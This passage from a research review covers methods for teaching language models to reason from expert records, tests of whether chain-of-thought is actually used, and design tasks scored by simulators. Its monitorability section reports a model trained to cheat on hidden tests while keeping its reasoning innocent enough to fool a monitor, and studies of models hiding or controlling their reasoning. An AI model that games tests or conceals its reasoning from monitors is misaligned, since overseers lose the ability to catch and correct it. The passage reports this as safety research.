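The Flop Hold'em models also played each other over 50,000 paired hands. LeAct beat direct imitation by 0.060 big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger compulsory bet) and expert iteration by 0.062. Expert iteration lost to direct imitation despite being closer to the solver, so being closer to the solver doesn't guarantee better play.

The block-stacking result, 58% of blocks placed in tasks that none of the model's teachers had solved, is harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues define progress as an average over 64 attempts. On that measure, the LeAct model placed only 35% of the blocks in tasks that its teachers had solved, down from 54% after the cold start, so it would be odd for it to do better on the tasks they hadn't solved. The 58% may instead come from the best of many attempts, a measure on which LeAct also led on the solved tasks,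 with 89%.

To test whether the score mattered, the researchers trained two models on explanations from the same pool for medium Leduc. One model was trained on the highest-scoring explanation for each situation, and the other on a random one. The first played better, which is good evidence that LeAct benefits from choosing explanations well, beyond having explanations to train on.

The comparison in Flop Hold'em probably put expert iteration at a disadvantage, because both it and LeAct trained on the solver's probabilities. In a second check, in medium Leduc, LeAct's error after two rounds was 0.16 when it trained on the solver's probabilities and 1.06 when it trained on the model's own. Expert iteration did better with the model's own probabilities, where its error was 0.44, than with the solver's, where it was 1.03.

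There are other reasons for caution, most importantly that no human expert supplied any of the actions. All the results come from one model with 8 billion parameters, which the researchers trained once per setting. The model couldn't write useful explanations at first, so they started by training it on explanations by stronger models, including versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT. For Liar's Dice, they used about 49,000 examples covering every situation. Expert iteration had the same start, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but the experiments don't show that solvers alone can teach a model to explain their moves. The researchers also left out reinforcement learning, arguing that their work concerns fine-tuning and that expert iteration roughly approximates reinforcement learning.

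### The thoughts behind a web page

Written text also records choices, since an author decides what to say next. In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) treat web pages as the compressed result of a longer thought process and try to reconstruct that process.

Researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, consecutive passages from web pages about mathematics and asked it to insert the background knowledge and reasoning behind the second passage. One page explained principal component analysis, which summarises data by the directions in which they vary most. The page said that the data must first be centred on zero but didn't explain why. The model added that without centring, the calculation would partly measure how far the average is from zero instead of how the data spread out.

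A model with 1.1 billion parameters scored 25.4% on MATH, a set of competition problems, after training on the expanded pages, compared with 5.7% after training on the original pages. Much of the improvement came from the style of the text, since training on paraphrases written like a chain of thought gave 19.4%. The remaining 6 points are the best estimate of what the inferred thoughts added, though some of that gain could come from facts GPT-4o-mini supplied that were not on the original pages.

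Ruan and colleagues also built a version in which the small model infers the thoughts itself. In training, each thought appears either before its passage, which teaches the model to use thoughts for prediction, or after it, which teaches the model to infer them. The model then writes several possible thoughts for each new passage, favours those that best account for it, and trains on the result. Its MATH scores improved over at least three rounds, and using four candidate thoughts per passage worked better than using fewer. The model needed a small amount of outside supervision to begin, but no stronger teacher after that.

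A web page is more like the records experts leave than a poker solver is. However, the evaluation measured whether the model got better at maths problems, and nobody asked the people who wrote the pages whether the inserted thoughts resembled their own.

### Other ways to learn from an expert's choice

TRICE (Phan et al., 2023), an early method of this kind, samples reasoning and keeps it if it reaches the right answer. It gives no credit for getting closer to that answer, and later methods use more informative signals.

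One option is to reward the model for the probability it assigns to the expert's answer. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compares several versions of this reward. For a given problem, the reward $\log p(y\mid x,z)$ ranks pieces of reasoning exactly as LeAct's score does, because $\log p(y\mid x)$ is the same for all of them. Unlike in LeAct, the model writes its reasoning without seeing the answer and learns by reinforcement.

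The logarithm matters for long answers. If a model assigns each token of a 200-token answer a 50% chance, the whole answer has a probability of about $10^{-60}$. Reasoning that raises each chance to 51% makes the answer about 50 times as likely, but its probability is still too close to zero for the model to learn from. The logarithm of that probability rises by about 4, which is a usable signal.

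On maths problems with short answers, the logarithmic reward worked as well as checking answers, or slightly better. On long answers that a program couldn't check, including proofs, it only matched ordinary fine-tuning without reasoning. The chain-of-thought also shrank early in training and stayed very short, and measures that kept it long made the results worse. This is a bad sign for training on experts' reports and proofs, because learning the text directly seems to have been easier for the model than learning to think before writing it.

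*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) introduces RARO, a method that trains one model in two roles without requiring it to reproduce the expert's exact words. As a writer, the model reasons and produces an answer. As a critic, it sees that answer beside the expert's and either picks which is the expert's or declares a tie. The critic gets a reward for picking correctly, and the writer gets one when the critic picks the writer's answer. Both get partial credit for ties, which keeps training stable when the two answers are equally good.

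| Training | Countdown (1.5 billion parameters) | Harder maths (7 billion) | Poems preferred to the expert's (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying expert answers | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Copying answers with reasoning that the model added afterwards | 12.5% | 48.6% | 5.1% |
| Probability of the expert's answer | 2.2% | 49.3% | 3.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Answer checks | 57.7% | 66.2% | – |

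In the number game Countdown, the model trained with RARO tried combinations, rejected results that were too high and tried again. Its training data contained only finished answers, with no examples of this trial and error. But in maths, the critic can label two matching answers a tie, so it works much like an answer key. Poetry is the more relevant test because it has no answer key, although GPT-5 judged the results.

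Another approach follows the expert more closely. Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, split a solution into steps and give the model the problem and the steps so far. The model writes private reasoning, then the next step. Training ignores the private reasoning and rewards the step for its similarity to the expert's:

$$R=\frac{2M}{T},$$

where $M$ is the amount of matching text and $T$ is the combined length of the two steps. If both are 40 characters long and 30 characters match, the reward is $60/80=0.75$.

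The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on an updated version of the thousand *s1* questions, with solutions by DeepSeek's R1. The model's average score on four sets of maths problems rose from 24.6% to 27.6%, and to 28.3% after further training with answer checks. Training with answer checks alone left the average at 24.5%, and training on R1's full reasoning lowered it to 16.6%. In software repair, the method fixed 14.8% of problems when the model was told which files to change, compared with 8.4% for an earlier model fine-tuned on demonstrations.

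Comparing text is a crude way to judge a step, since a different but equally good step can score badly. Deng and colleagues also found that showing the model the heading of the next step helps. This reveals little in routine work, but in the windmill problem a heading such as "Choose a balanced line" would reveal the main idea.

*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) extracts the intermediate results from a reference solution and rewards a model's attempt for each one it reaches. The attempt doesn't have to match the expert's wording or route, and if it gets to the final answer another way, it receives full credit for the results it skipped. The method would be close to copying if every token counted as an intermediate result, and an ordinary outcome reward if only the final answer did. On very hard maths problems,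 the model made progress with these partial rewards but not with outcome rewards. An attempt at the windmill problem that included the observation that the counts stay constant could earn some reward even if it never became a proof.

Two studies used records from people. *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) started from 4,428 olympiad-level problems with reference solutions. When a 4-billion-parameter model solved a problem in fewer than a quarter of its attempts, the researchers showed it part of the solution as a hint and had it reason from the beginning in its own way. Fine-tuning the model on the resulting reasoning and its unaided successes made later reinforcement learning faster and raised the model's final scores on three sets of contest problems. Fine-tuning directly on the human solutions did much worse, which fits the earlier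 evidence that small models learn more easily from reasoning written in a familiar style.

The other study, *R³* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026), used recordings of people packing groceries with a simulated two-armed robot, which they operated by remote control. The recordings were labelled with short instructions, such as which item to pack next, but nobody had written down what the operators were thinking. Given the scene, a model generated some reasoning and then an instruction, which a separate controller carried out. The training reward was 1 if the instruction matched the recorded one and 0 otherwise. On 12 new tasks, the model succeeded 47.9% of the time, compared with 38.0% for a copy that learned the instructions without reasoning and 23.3% for the original model with reasoning. This is the most direct evidence here that people's actions can teach a model to reason usefully, though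 packing groceries takes far less expertise than designing a machine.

The methods differ in what the model knows when it writes the reasoning:

| Method | Expert material | Does the model see the expert's choice first? | What training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRICE, Phan and colleagues | Answers | No | Reasoning that reaches the right answer |
| LeAct, Yang and colleagues | Actions | Yes, in rough terms | Reasoning that makes the action more likely |
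| Latent thoughts, Ruan and colleagues | Web text | Yes | Thoughts that account for the text |
| Answer likelihood, Kwiatkowski and colleagues | Answers | No | Reasoning that makes the answer more likely |
| RARO, Cai and colleagues | Answers | No | Answers that the critic takes for the expert's |
| Step matching, Deng and colleagues | Solution steps | Only earlier steps and a heading | A next step worded like the expert's |
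| Point matching, Fu and colleagues | Intermediate results | No | Reaching those results or the goal |
| Guided fine-tuning, Wu, Li and colleagues | Solutions | Partly | Reasoning that reaches the right answer |
| Robot reasoning, Wu, Qu and colleagues | Instructions | No | Giving the recorded instruction |

### Reconstruction or rationalisation?

Reasoning that predicts an expert's choice may not be the reasoning the expert used. In Maier's two-cord experiment, a professor explained his solution with a story about swinging monkeys, though a hint had probably produced it. His story would still score well on LeAct's formula.

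The objection applies differently to poker solvers, which adjust tables of numbers without thinking about what an opponent's bet implies. LeAct has no verbal reasoning to recover from a solver, so it invents explanations, which are best judged by whether they help the model play. Human engineers, however, do reason about their decisions, and getting that reasoning right matters if we want the model to share an engineer's judgement in cases the records don't cover.

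Rationalisations can also make poor training data. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, adding the model's own after-the-fact reasoning to the expert answers cut accuracy on Countdown from 40.7% to 12.5%, although it helped the largest model with harder maths.

LeAct's score doesn't fully guard against them. The model writes its explanations with the expert's strategy in view, and the mathematics requires a correction for that. The full weight of an explanation is proportional to

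$$e^{\Delta}\times\frac{p(z\mid x)}{q(z\mid x,y)},$$

where $q(z\mid x,y)$ is the chance of writing $z$ after seeing the expert's choice. Suppose one explanation doubles the chance of the expert's action, and the model is as likely to write it with or without seeing that action. Its weight is $2\times1=2$. Another explanation quadruples the chance, but the model is 100 times less likely to think of it unaided. Its weight is $4\times0.01=0.04$. The full formula strongly prefers the first explanation, while LeAct drops the fraction, which is difficult to compute, and prefers the second.

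Yang and colleagues argue that the fraction varies little among explanations of the same action. Their evidence is the random-selection test and a check that two ways of calculating $\Delta$ usually agree, but neither measures the fraction itself. The fraction could vary enormously for a proof like the windmill's, whose first line makes sense mainly in hindsight.

The simplest rationalisation is to repeat the answer. When the researchers trained LeAct on the model's own probabilities instead of the solver's, 93.6% of the explanations restated the solver's strategy. The researchers' main defence is that explanations without the solver's exact probabilities scored higher on average than those that quoted them. But that check searched for numbers to three decimal places, so it would miss an explanation that said "usually fold here".

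Held-out tests are a better defence against this. In a new situation, the model has no expert choice to repeat, so it must choose a good action from the situation alone. LeAct's lead on new cards and the robot model's success on new packing tasks are therefore hard to explain if the training reasoning only restated the experts' choices. Wu, Qu and colleagues also removed the reasoning while a trained model was arranging blocks on a table. Its success rate at forming a V shape fell from 69% to 20%, but its success rate at clearing half of the table did not fall.

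None of this shows that the reconstructed reasoning matches the expert's. The block-arranging experiments include a rare direct comparison, because the expert was Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote down its reasoning as it chose each instruction. The researchers trained one model on that recorded reasoning and another on reasoning that Gemini wrote afterwards to explain the same instructions. Averaged over 14 tasks, the first model succeeded 35.4% of the time and the second 34.1%. This is encouraging for anyone who only needs a capable model, but it also means we can't tell from success on new tasks whether the training reasoning was recorded or reconstructed. The researchers point out that Gemini may find its own choices unusually easy to explain, and that the result could differ for human experts.

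A new situation can rule out a wrong explanation of an expert's choice only if that explanation predicts a different choice from the one the expert would make. For example, an engineer might make a bracket 5 mm thick because a thinner one cracked under vibration, while a model infers that the engineer chose 5 mm because the supplier stocks 5 mm sheet. Both explanations predict 5 mm for every similar bracket from that supplier. Their predictions differ when the bracket moves to a part of the machine that doesn't vibrate, or when the supplier starts selling 4 mm sheet. Random samples from past projects may contain no such cases, so a tester would have to construct them and ask the engineer what to do. Experts could also think aloud on some problems, with the recordings kept out of training, so that testers can check whether the model considers and rejects the same options.

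## Whether the written reasoning is used and can be checked

Comparing a model's chain-of-thought with a recording of an expert thinking aloud makes sense only if the model uses what it writes. A model could choose a 5 mm bracket before writing anything, then add a paragraph about vibration that had no effect on the design, and a check of the final answer would still reward it.

### Two tests of a chain-of-thought

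Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measure two properties. Causal importance is about the model: does its answer change if someone cuts the reasoning short? The researchers stop the reasoning after each token in turn and make the model answer at once. If $p_k$ is the probability of the model's final answer after the first $k$ of $T$ tokens, the score is

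$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k,\,p_T).$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. Its maximum is 1 when measured in bits. The divergence between 10% and 90% is 0.53 bits, while the divergence between 88% and 90% is less than 0.001 bits.

The sufficiency test checks whether the reasoning contains everything a reader needs from the question. The researchers delete the answer from the reasoning and give the rest to another model, once with the question and once without it. The reasoning passes if the model gives the same answer both times.

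Take the fraction 16/62, which simplifies to 8/31. Here are two things a model might write:

- "16 ÷ 2 = 8 and 62 ÷ 2 = 31, so 8 goes on top and 31 below." Anyone can recover the answer from this, so it is sufficient. But if the model was already 99% sure of 8/31, cutting the text changes nothing, and it has almost no causal importance.
- "Divide by the common factor and don't cross out the sixes." Suppose the model usually answers 1/2 without this reminder and 8/31 with it. The text is causally important, but a reader who hasn't seen the fraction can't get an answer from it.

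Causal importance averages over all the cutting points, so a text whose first word settles the answer scores close to 0 even if the model needed that word. The score can also be too high if the model answers badly from a cut-off text only because it was trained on complete ones. The sufficiency test is lenient, since a text can pass by repeating the question.

### Forty puzzles

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 40 kinds of puzzle that a program can grade, such as small Sudokus and sequences of operations on a grid of numbers. They trained it on each kind separately and rewarded only the answer. Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. On the grid task, the model's answers improved while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan. When they trained a Llama model of similar size on futoshiki, a number-placing puzzle, its reasoning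 was eventually just "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from its instructions.

The researchers suspected that the model could do many of these tasks without written reasoning, so they also trained copies to answer immediately. These copies finished about 5 points more accurate on average than the ones that wrote reasoning on tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, but 18 points less accurate on the other tasks. So the reasoning became empty mostly on tasks where the model didn't need it.

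Causal importance and sufficiency both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. The exact threshold probably doesn't matter, because both measures also improved on the hardest problems in the MATH set, where accuracy rose by 45 points, from 11% to 56%. Causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51, and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. Competition problems are difficult to solve without writing out the steps, so the model benefits from using what it writes.

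A few demonstrations repaired much of the damage. For eight tasks on which both measures had fallen to almost nothing, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on reasoning by OpenAI's o3-mini, leaving out the final answers, and then trained it on answer checks as before. The approximate scores at the end were:

| Demonstrations | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
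| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose, from about 30% without demonstrations to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. The model therefore learned ways of solving the puzzles from the demonstrations that it had not learned from answer checks alone.

The other repair, by Yu and colleagues, needed no demonstrations. It added one of the two measures to the reward for a correct answer. Training on either measure generally improved both and left accuracy about the same. To check that the model wasn't just copying the question into its reasoning, they scored sufficiency again with any paraphrase of the question removed, and the improvement remained. But the extra reward didn't reliably help on tasks the model could almost never solve, where it had no good reasoning to strengthen.

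These results come from small models solving short puzzles with at most 1,024 tokens of reasoning. A network can learn to flip a small grid of numbers internally, but is much less likely to plan a machine that way. A 7-billion-parameter model did somewhat better. The sufficiency of its reasoning generally rose with training, although causal importance stayed close to zero on some tasks.

### Search logs from the wrong maze

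A text can pass both of Yu and colleagues' tests and still contain invalid steps. Checking every step of ordinary prose is hard, so *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) used reasoning that a program can check completely. Its models had to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. The reasoning was the log of A*, a standard search method that repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest sum of steps taken so far and estimated distance to the goal. Each entry records a cell and these two numbers. A program replays the log and rejects it if any entry is illegal, such as one that explores a wall.

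The researchers trained small models from scratch, without any human text, on 500,000 mazes. Some models learned from correct search logs, and others from swapped logs, which paired each maze and its correct path with the search log of a different maze. The researchers then applied GRPO, rewarding correct paths.

| Mazes | Logs in training | Correct paths before GRPO | Share of those with a valid log | Correct paths after GRPO | Share of those with a valid log |
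|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Correct | 79.9% | 97.1% | 89.6% | 98.2% |
| Without loops | Swapped | 83.3% | 0% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Cave-like | Correct | 56.2% | 81.1% | 89.1% | 43.4% |
| Cave-like | Swapped | 89.1% | 0% | 98.5% | 0% |

A model trained only on the paths, without logs, solved 10.0% of the loop-free mazes. Writing a log therefore helped a lot, even when the log was about the wrong maze. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, which had already been trained on human text, gave largely similar results.

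The fall from 81.1% to 43.4% may reflect only a few more errors by a model that still followed the search method closely, because one illegal entry makes a whole log invalid. If a log has 500 entries and errors occur independently, those figures correspond to error rates of about 0.04% and 0.17% per entry. The results with swapped logs are harder to explain this way, since none of those logs was valid and the models still found more paths.

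It is unclear why irrelevant logs help. Each extra token gives the network another round of computation before it has to produce a path. The model may also have learned facts from the logs that hold in every maze, such as which cells are neighbours. As the researchers swapped a larger share of the logs, accuracy first fell, then recovered as the share approached 100%. They conclude that consistency matters more than correctness.

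The experiment doesn't establish that a model's written steps are generally useless. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) found that performance hardly changed when everything except numbers and symbols was removed from chains-of-thought for tasks such as multiplication. Only the intermediate results mattered. *State over Tokens* (2025) offers a way to reconcile the two findings. A model keeps no working memory between tokens apart from what it can recompute from the text, so the text carries the state of its calculation forward. A token can carry that state without meaning the same thing to the model as it does to an English reader.

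Familiar phrases such as R1-Zero's "wait" are therefore weak evidence of expert reasoning. Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily mean harder thinking. For one of Valmeekam and colleagues' models, the rank correlation between log length and maze difficulty was 0.98 on mazes like those in its training, but 0.02 on unfamiliar mazes.

### Why unused text survives training

Reinforcement learning can preserve text that doesn't help, because the update reinforces whatever accompanies success, whether or not it caused the success.

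Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem, and four of them include a written calculation. Early in training, three of those four are right, but only one of the other four is. With half the attempts right, each success counts +1 and each failure −1, so writing the calculation gets a total push of $3-1=+2$. Later, the model learns to find the answer without the calculation, and all eight attempts succeed. Every score now equals the average, so training doesn't push the model to keep or drop the calculation. In Barzilai and colleagues' terms, the calculation has a task-advantage ratio of 1.

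Some researchers call the leftover text vestigial reasoning, after organs that have lost their original function. GRPO's penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model can help preserve this text. Without enough to preserve it, the text can decay, as it did in the futoshiki puzzle.

Penalizing length would remove some of the waste, but it can also remove steps that a reader needs. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly. A judge rated how complete and readable its reasoning was on graduate-level science questions, and the rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4.

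### Reading the reasoning to oversee the model

Developers increasingly rely on a monitor, usually another language model, to check a model's chain-of-thought for signs of misbehaviour. Whether this works depends partly on how the model learned to reason.

Demonstrations tend to keep reasoning readable to humans, because training penalizes the model for every token that departs from a readable example. Outcome rewards don't require readable reasoning, and R1-Zero's mixture of English and Chinese was an early example of the result. But a model trained on demonstrations can still copy their form without their content, as the maze models did with search logs.

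Rewarding a model for how its reasoning looks can be worse than not rewarding the reasoning at all. Anwar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to pass the visible tests on programming problems while avoiding detection by a monitor that read its reasoning. The model learned to write programs that passed those tests but failed hidden ones, and its reasoning looked innocent. The monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating programs. This complicates the argument that judging steps is safer than judging outcomes, because a judge who sees only the text may reward the model for writing acceptable steps while it does something else.

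Their remedy rewards reasoning that helps to predict what the model then does. For a question $x$, reasoning $z$ and output $o$, the reward is

$$\frac{1}{|o|}\Big[\log p(o\mid x,z)-\log\overline{p}(o\mid x)\Big],$$

where $|o|$ is the length of the output and $\overline{p}$ is its average probability across several pieces of reasoning for the same question. Apart from the division by length, this is essentially LeAct's score with the model's own output in place of the expert's action. A further constraint discourages the model from changing which outputs follow from a given text, so that it can't easily invent a private code. After this training, the monitor caught 37.4% of the cheating programs and wrongly flagged 3.9% of the others. Rewarding longer reasoning instead raised the catch rate only to 3.9%. Most of the cheating still escaped, so the method repairs part of the damage.

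#### Evidence from large models

Results for leading models in 2025 were fairly encouraging. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rate whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contained everything needed to reach the answer, which is close to sufficiency. Several leading models scored highly on difficult tests. *Monitoring Monitorability*, from OpenAI, found that monitors did better when they could read a model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions, and that longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor.

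Evidence also suggests that models can't easily disguise their reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026) tested whether 13 models could change how they reasoned when told to, for example by avoiding certain words. They complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Reinforcement learning on maths cut one open model's compliance rate by more than a factor of ten.

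By the end of 2026, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) had found that reinforcement learning can also increase a model's control over its reasoning, so the earlier fall in control was not a general rule. Models that were better at predicting text in pretraining could also solve more problems without writing any reasoning. OpenAI expects monitoring to become harder as models improve.

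The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI as describing a "substantial decrease" in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability compared with previous models. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that the concern comes largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, and that they saw no sign of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text.

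Without writing any working, Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report on tests by the UK AI Security Institute. The limit for earlier models was problems that would take about 6 minutes. The institute's own account, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

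This matters for comparing models with experts as well as for safety. If a model solves the windmill problem without mentioning the convex hull, it may never have considered that approach, or it may have rejected it without writing that down. Longer work should leave more written evidence, because a model has to carry its results forward somehow. The institute also found that recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

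## Complete design and research projects

Almost all the models discussed so far were given a problem someone had already defined. Engineers and researchers often start with a vague need, and much of their skill lies in turning it into a problem they can solve. End-to-end design reasoning is the thinking that takes a project from that need to a finished result, including weighing options and trade-offs, testing and revising. A large project produces far more documentation than a contest problem, so its files look like a promising source of expert reasoning.

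### What a project writes down

A student team building a rocket for a competition to fly to 10,000 feet (3,048 metres) goes through roughly the same stages as a software team building a booking service for a clinic, although real projects jump back and forth between stages.

| Stage | Rocket team's records | Software team's records | What usually goes unrecorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Competition rules, a specification | Requests from the clinic, a task list | Needs that nobody voiced |
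| Options | Sketches, a notebook | A design document | Ideas dismissed in seconds |
| Rejected options | A few notebook pages | A section on alternatives, abandoned changes | Most of the reasons |
| Trade-offs | Spreadsheets of mass and cost | Comments from reviewers | How much of one quality people would give up for another |
| Tests | Flight data, broken parts | Test logs, reports of failures | Why the team chose those tests |
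| Revisions | Saved versions of the drawings | The history of the code | Which test led to which change |

Computer-aided design (CAD) programs often store the operations that built a part, and the saved versions show how it changed. Suppose the saved versions show that the rocket's fins shrank from 12 cm to 9 cm two days after a windy test flight. Large fins make a rocket turn into the wind, so a model could guess that the team was trying to reduce that turning. But the files would look the same if the team had shrunk the fins because it was out of carbon fibre.

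Code histories are better in this respect. Programmers normally attach a short message to each change, and reviewers often argue about the change in writing before they accept it. Proposals that nobody accepted may stay visible too. However, many programmers remove their false starts before sharing their work, as mathematicians do when they write up a proof.

Inventors must explain in a patent how to make and use the invention, and they usually point out the flaws in earlier ones, but they don't have to describe their own failed versions. Lab notebooks are a better record of failure because researchers are supposed to enter every experiment, whether or not it worked, but most notebooks are never made public.

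Rejected options appear mainly in design documents. People often write these to win approval for a choice they have already made, so the alternatives they list tend to be plausible ones with neat arguments against them. An idea that a senior engineer dismissed in ten seconds won't be listed, although knowing what to dismiss is a large part of the engineer's skill.

Project records therefore cover tests, revisions and finished designs well, requirements less well, and rejected options and trade-offs hardly at all. This ordering is an inference from why people keep each kind of record, and a count of real archives could change it. It agrees with the study in which surgeons left out more of their decisions than of their actions when teaching.

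### Buying records of expert work

AI companies now pay for some of what is missing from public text. WIRED's *OpenAI Is Asking Contractors to Upload Work From Past Jobs* (2026), which draws on records from OpenAI and the training-data supplier Handshake AI, reports that OpenAI asked contractors to upload real assignments from their current and past jobs. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*, each contribution pairs the original request, such as a manager's instruction, with the finished document, spreadsheet or code. OpenAI preferred complex work that had taken a long time.

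WIRED describes the purpose as a human baseline for evaluating models, while Outlook Business also mentions training. In either case, the request and the deliverable are the $x$ and $y$ of the earlier formula, and $z$, the reasoning between them, is still missing. An evaluator can use the pair to judge whether a model's report is as good as a person's. Someone could also try to reconstruct the reasoning, but this is difficult. The upload doesn't show that the contractor spent three days on a version that the manager rejected.

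Some AI researchers record more than that. The Information's *Researchers Record Their Work So AI Can Do Their Jobs* describes people who keep recordings so that future models can learn their jobs. They imagine a new AI colleague starting with transcripts of every meeting and a log of every decision made on a computer. The log could include a design that an engineer edited for an hour and then deleted, and a meeting transcript might include a remark that explains why. This is much closer to a record of thinking, but only where people happen to think aloud, and colleagues who know each other well leave a lot unsaid.

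A third approach creates new practice tasks instead of collecting past work. The Information's *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion* describes startups that hire experts in fields such as medicine, law and software engineering, and build simulated versions of programs such as Salesforce and Excel. Their contracts with AI labs run from hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars. A model can practice in these simulations thousands of times without its mistakes affecting real customers, and a check of the finished files can supply the reward. The model has to find its own way to complete the task. But whoever builds the task has already decided what the customer needs, so the model gets little practice at working that out.

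### A rocket designed against a simulator

A simulator can check a physical design, much as an answer key can check a maths answer. In *LLMs for Engineering*, Simonds (2025) connected language models to RocketPy, a rocket flight simulator that has predicted the maximum altitude of real rockets to within 2%. A model chose nearly 30 settings, including the motor, fin dimensions, materials and parachute size, and RocketPy then simulated the rocket's flight.

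The first challenge was based on the 10,000-foot competition. Let $h$ be the altitude reached in metres, $d$ the distance in metres from the launch site to the landing point, $c$ the cost in dollars and $v$ the landing speed in metres per second. $S$ is 1 if the rocket survives and 0 if it breaks. The reward was

$$0.5\Big(1-\tfrac{|h-3048|}{3048}\Big)+0.1S+0.1\Big(1-\tfrac{d}{914}\Big)+0.15\Big(1-\tfrac{c}{1000}\Big)+0.15\Big(1-\tfrac{v}{25}\Big),$$

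with any negative bracket counted as 0. Take a $600 rocket that climbs to 2,743 metres, 10% too low, and lands intact 300 metres away at 5 metres per second. It earns 0.45 for altitude, 0.10 for surviving, 0.07 for landing nearby, 0.06 for cost and 0.12 for its gentle landing, or about 80 points out of 100. In the second challenge, the rocket had to land at a target 5.7 km away, and accuracy counted for 75% of the score.

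Simonds trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, the method that compares attempts. The prompt contained the reward formula, the list of motors and one example design, with a warning that the example did not show what a good design looks like. Simonds also asked the model for its full reasoning, but the reward depended only on the flight. For comparison, a person with several years of university rocketry experience got ten attempts at each challenge, and larger models of the time also revised their designs after seeing the results.

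| Designer | Altitude challenge, best score | Landing challenge, best score |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 76.6 | 91.6 |
| Claude 3.7, revising with feedback | 75.7 | about 69 |
| OpenAI's o1, revising with feedback | about 69 | 71.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training | 80.0 | 95.6 |

The trained model didn't depend on one lucky design. By the end of training on the landing challenge, its attempts averaged about 94 points, more than the person's best. Its best rocket landed within 12 metres of the target. A lead of 4 points is worth about 300 metres of accuracy under this scoring, although some of it could come from a cheaper rocket or a softer landing. (The printed formula for the landing score has weights that add up to only 0.9, which would make 95.6 impossible. The weights in the text add up to 1.)

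This is good evidence that a training signal can produce an expert-level design without demonstrations of the reasoning behind it, but weaker evidence that it can teach the reasoning. Simonds reports scores only on the two challenges used for training, and no tests with a new target or different wind. A model that sees the same problem thousands of times can learn which fin size scores well without learning why. The model's written calculations might also be unnecessary, like the reasoning that shrank to a placeholder in the puzzle experiments.

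The person also learned from far fewer flights, improving from 44 with the first design to 76.6 with the fifth on the altitude challenge. The model trained for 50 steps with 64 attempts each, or 3,200 flights. At $65 for the cheapest motor on the list, the same training with real rockets would use more than $200,000 worth of motors. The trained model improved through updates to its network, and nobody tested whether it could revise a design in response to a flight report. Simonds's suggestion that reinforcement learning fixes the larger models' difficulty with revising designs is therefore untested.

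The study skips the early stages of a real project. A person had already turned the competition into requirements, listed the available motors and decided that cost and landing speed mattered equally. If real users cared more about the payload's safety, the model would have had no way to find out. The study also included only one human competitor, so it can't show how the model would fare against a professional team.

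*An apple picking model for AI R and D* describes a newer result from software. TTT-Discover (Yuksekgonul and colleagues, January 2026) keeps training a model while it works on a single problem. The model designed a program for one of the calculations in AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The program was more than 15% better than the best human versions. The engineers who had set the task said its strategy was similar to that of the best human designs but better executed, particularly because it merged more of the complex operations. As with the rockets, someone had expressed the goal as a number before the model began.

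### One score for a long project

A rocket has many parts, but the model designed it in a single response and got its score as soon as the simulation ended. A team might take six months to build a clinic's booking service, and a poor choice of database might cause trouble only two years later, when the clinic has ten times as many patients. Rewarding the whole project then means working out which of thousands of decisions deserve the credit.

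A simplified calculation gives a sense of the difficulty. Suppose about half of all projects succeed, and one decision changes the chance of success by $d$. To see that difference clearly (at two standard errors), a trainer needs about

$$n=\frac{2}{d^2}$$

projects with the decision and the same number without it. A decision that raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points takes 50 projects of each kind. One that raises it by 5 points takes 800. A simulator can fly 1,600 rockets, but no software company can build 1,600 booking services to learn whether a database was a good choice.

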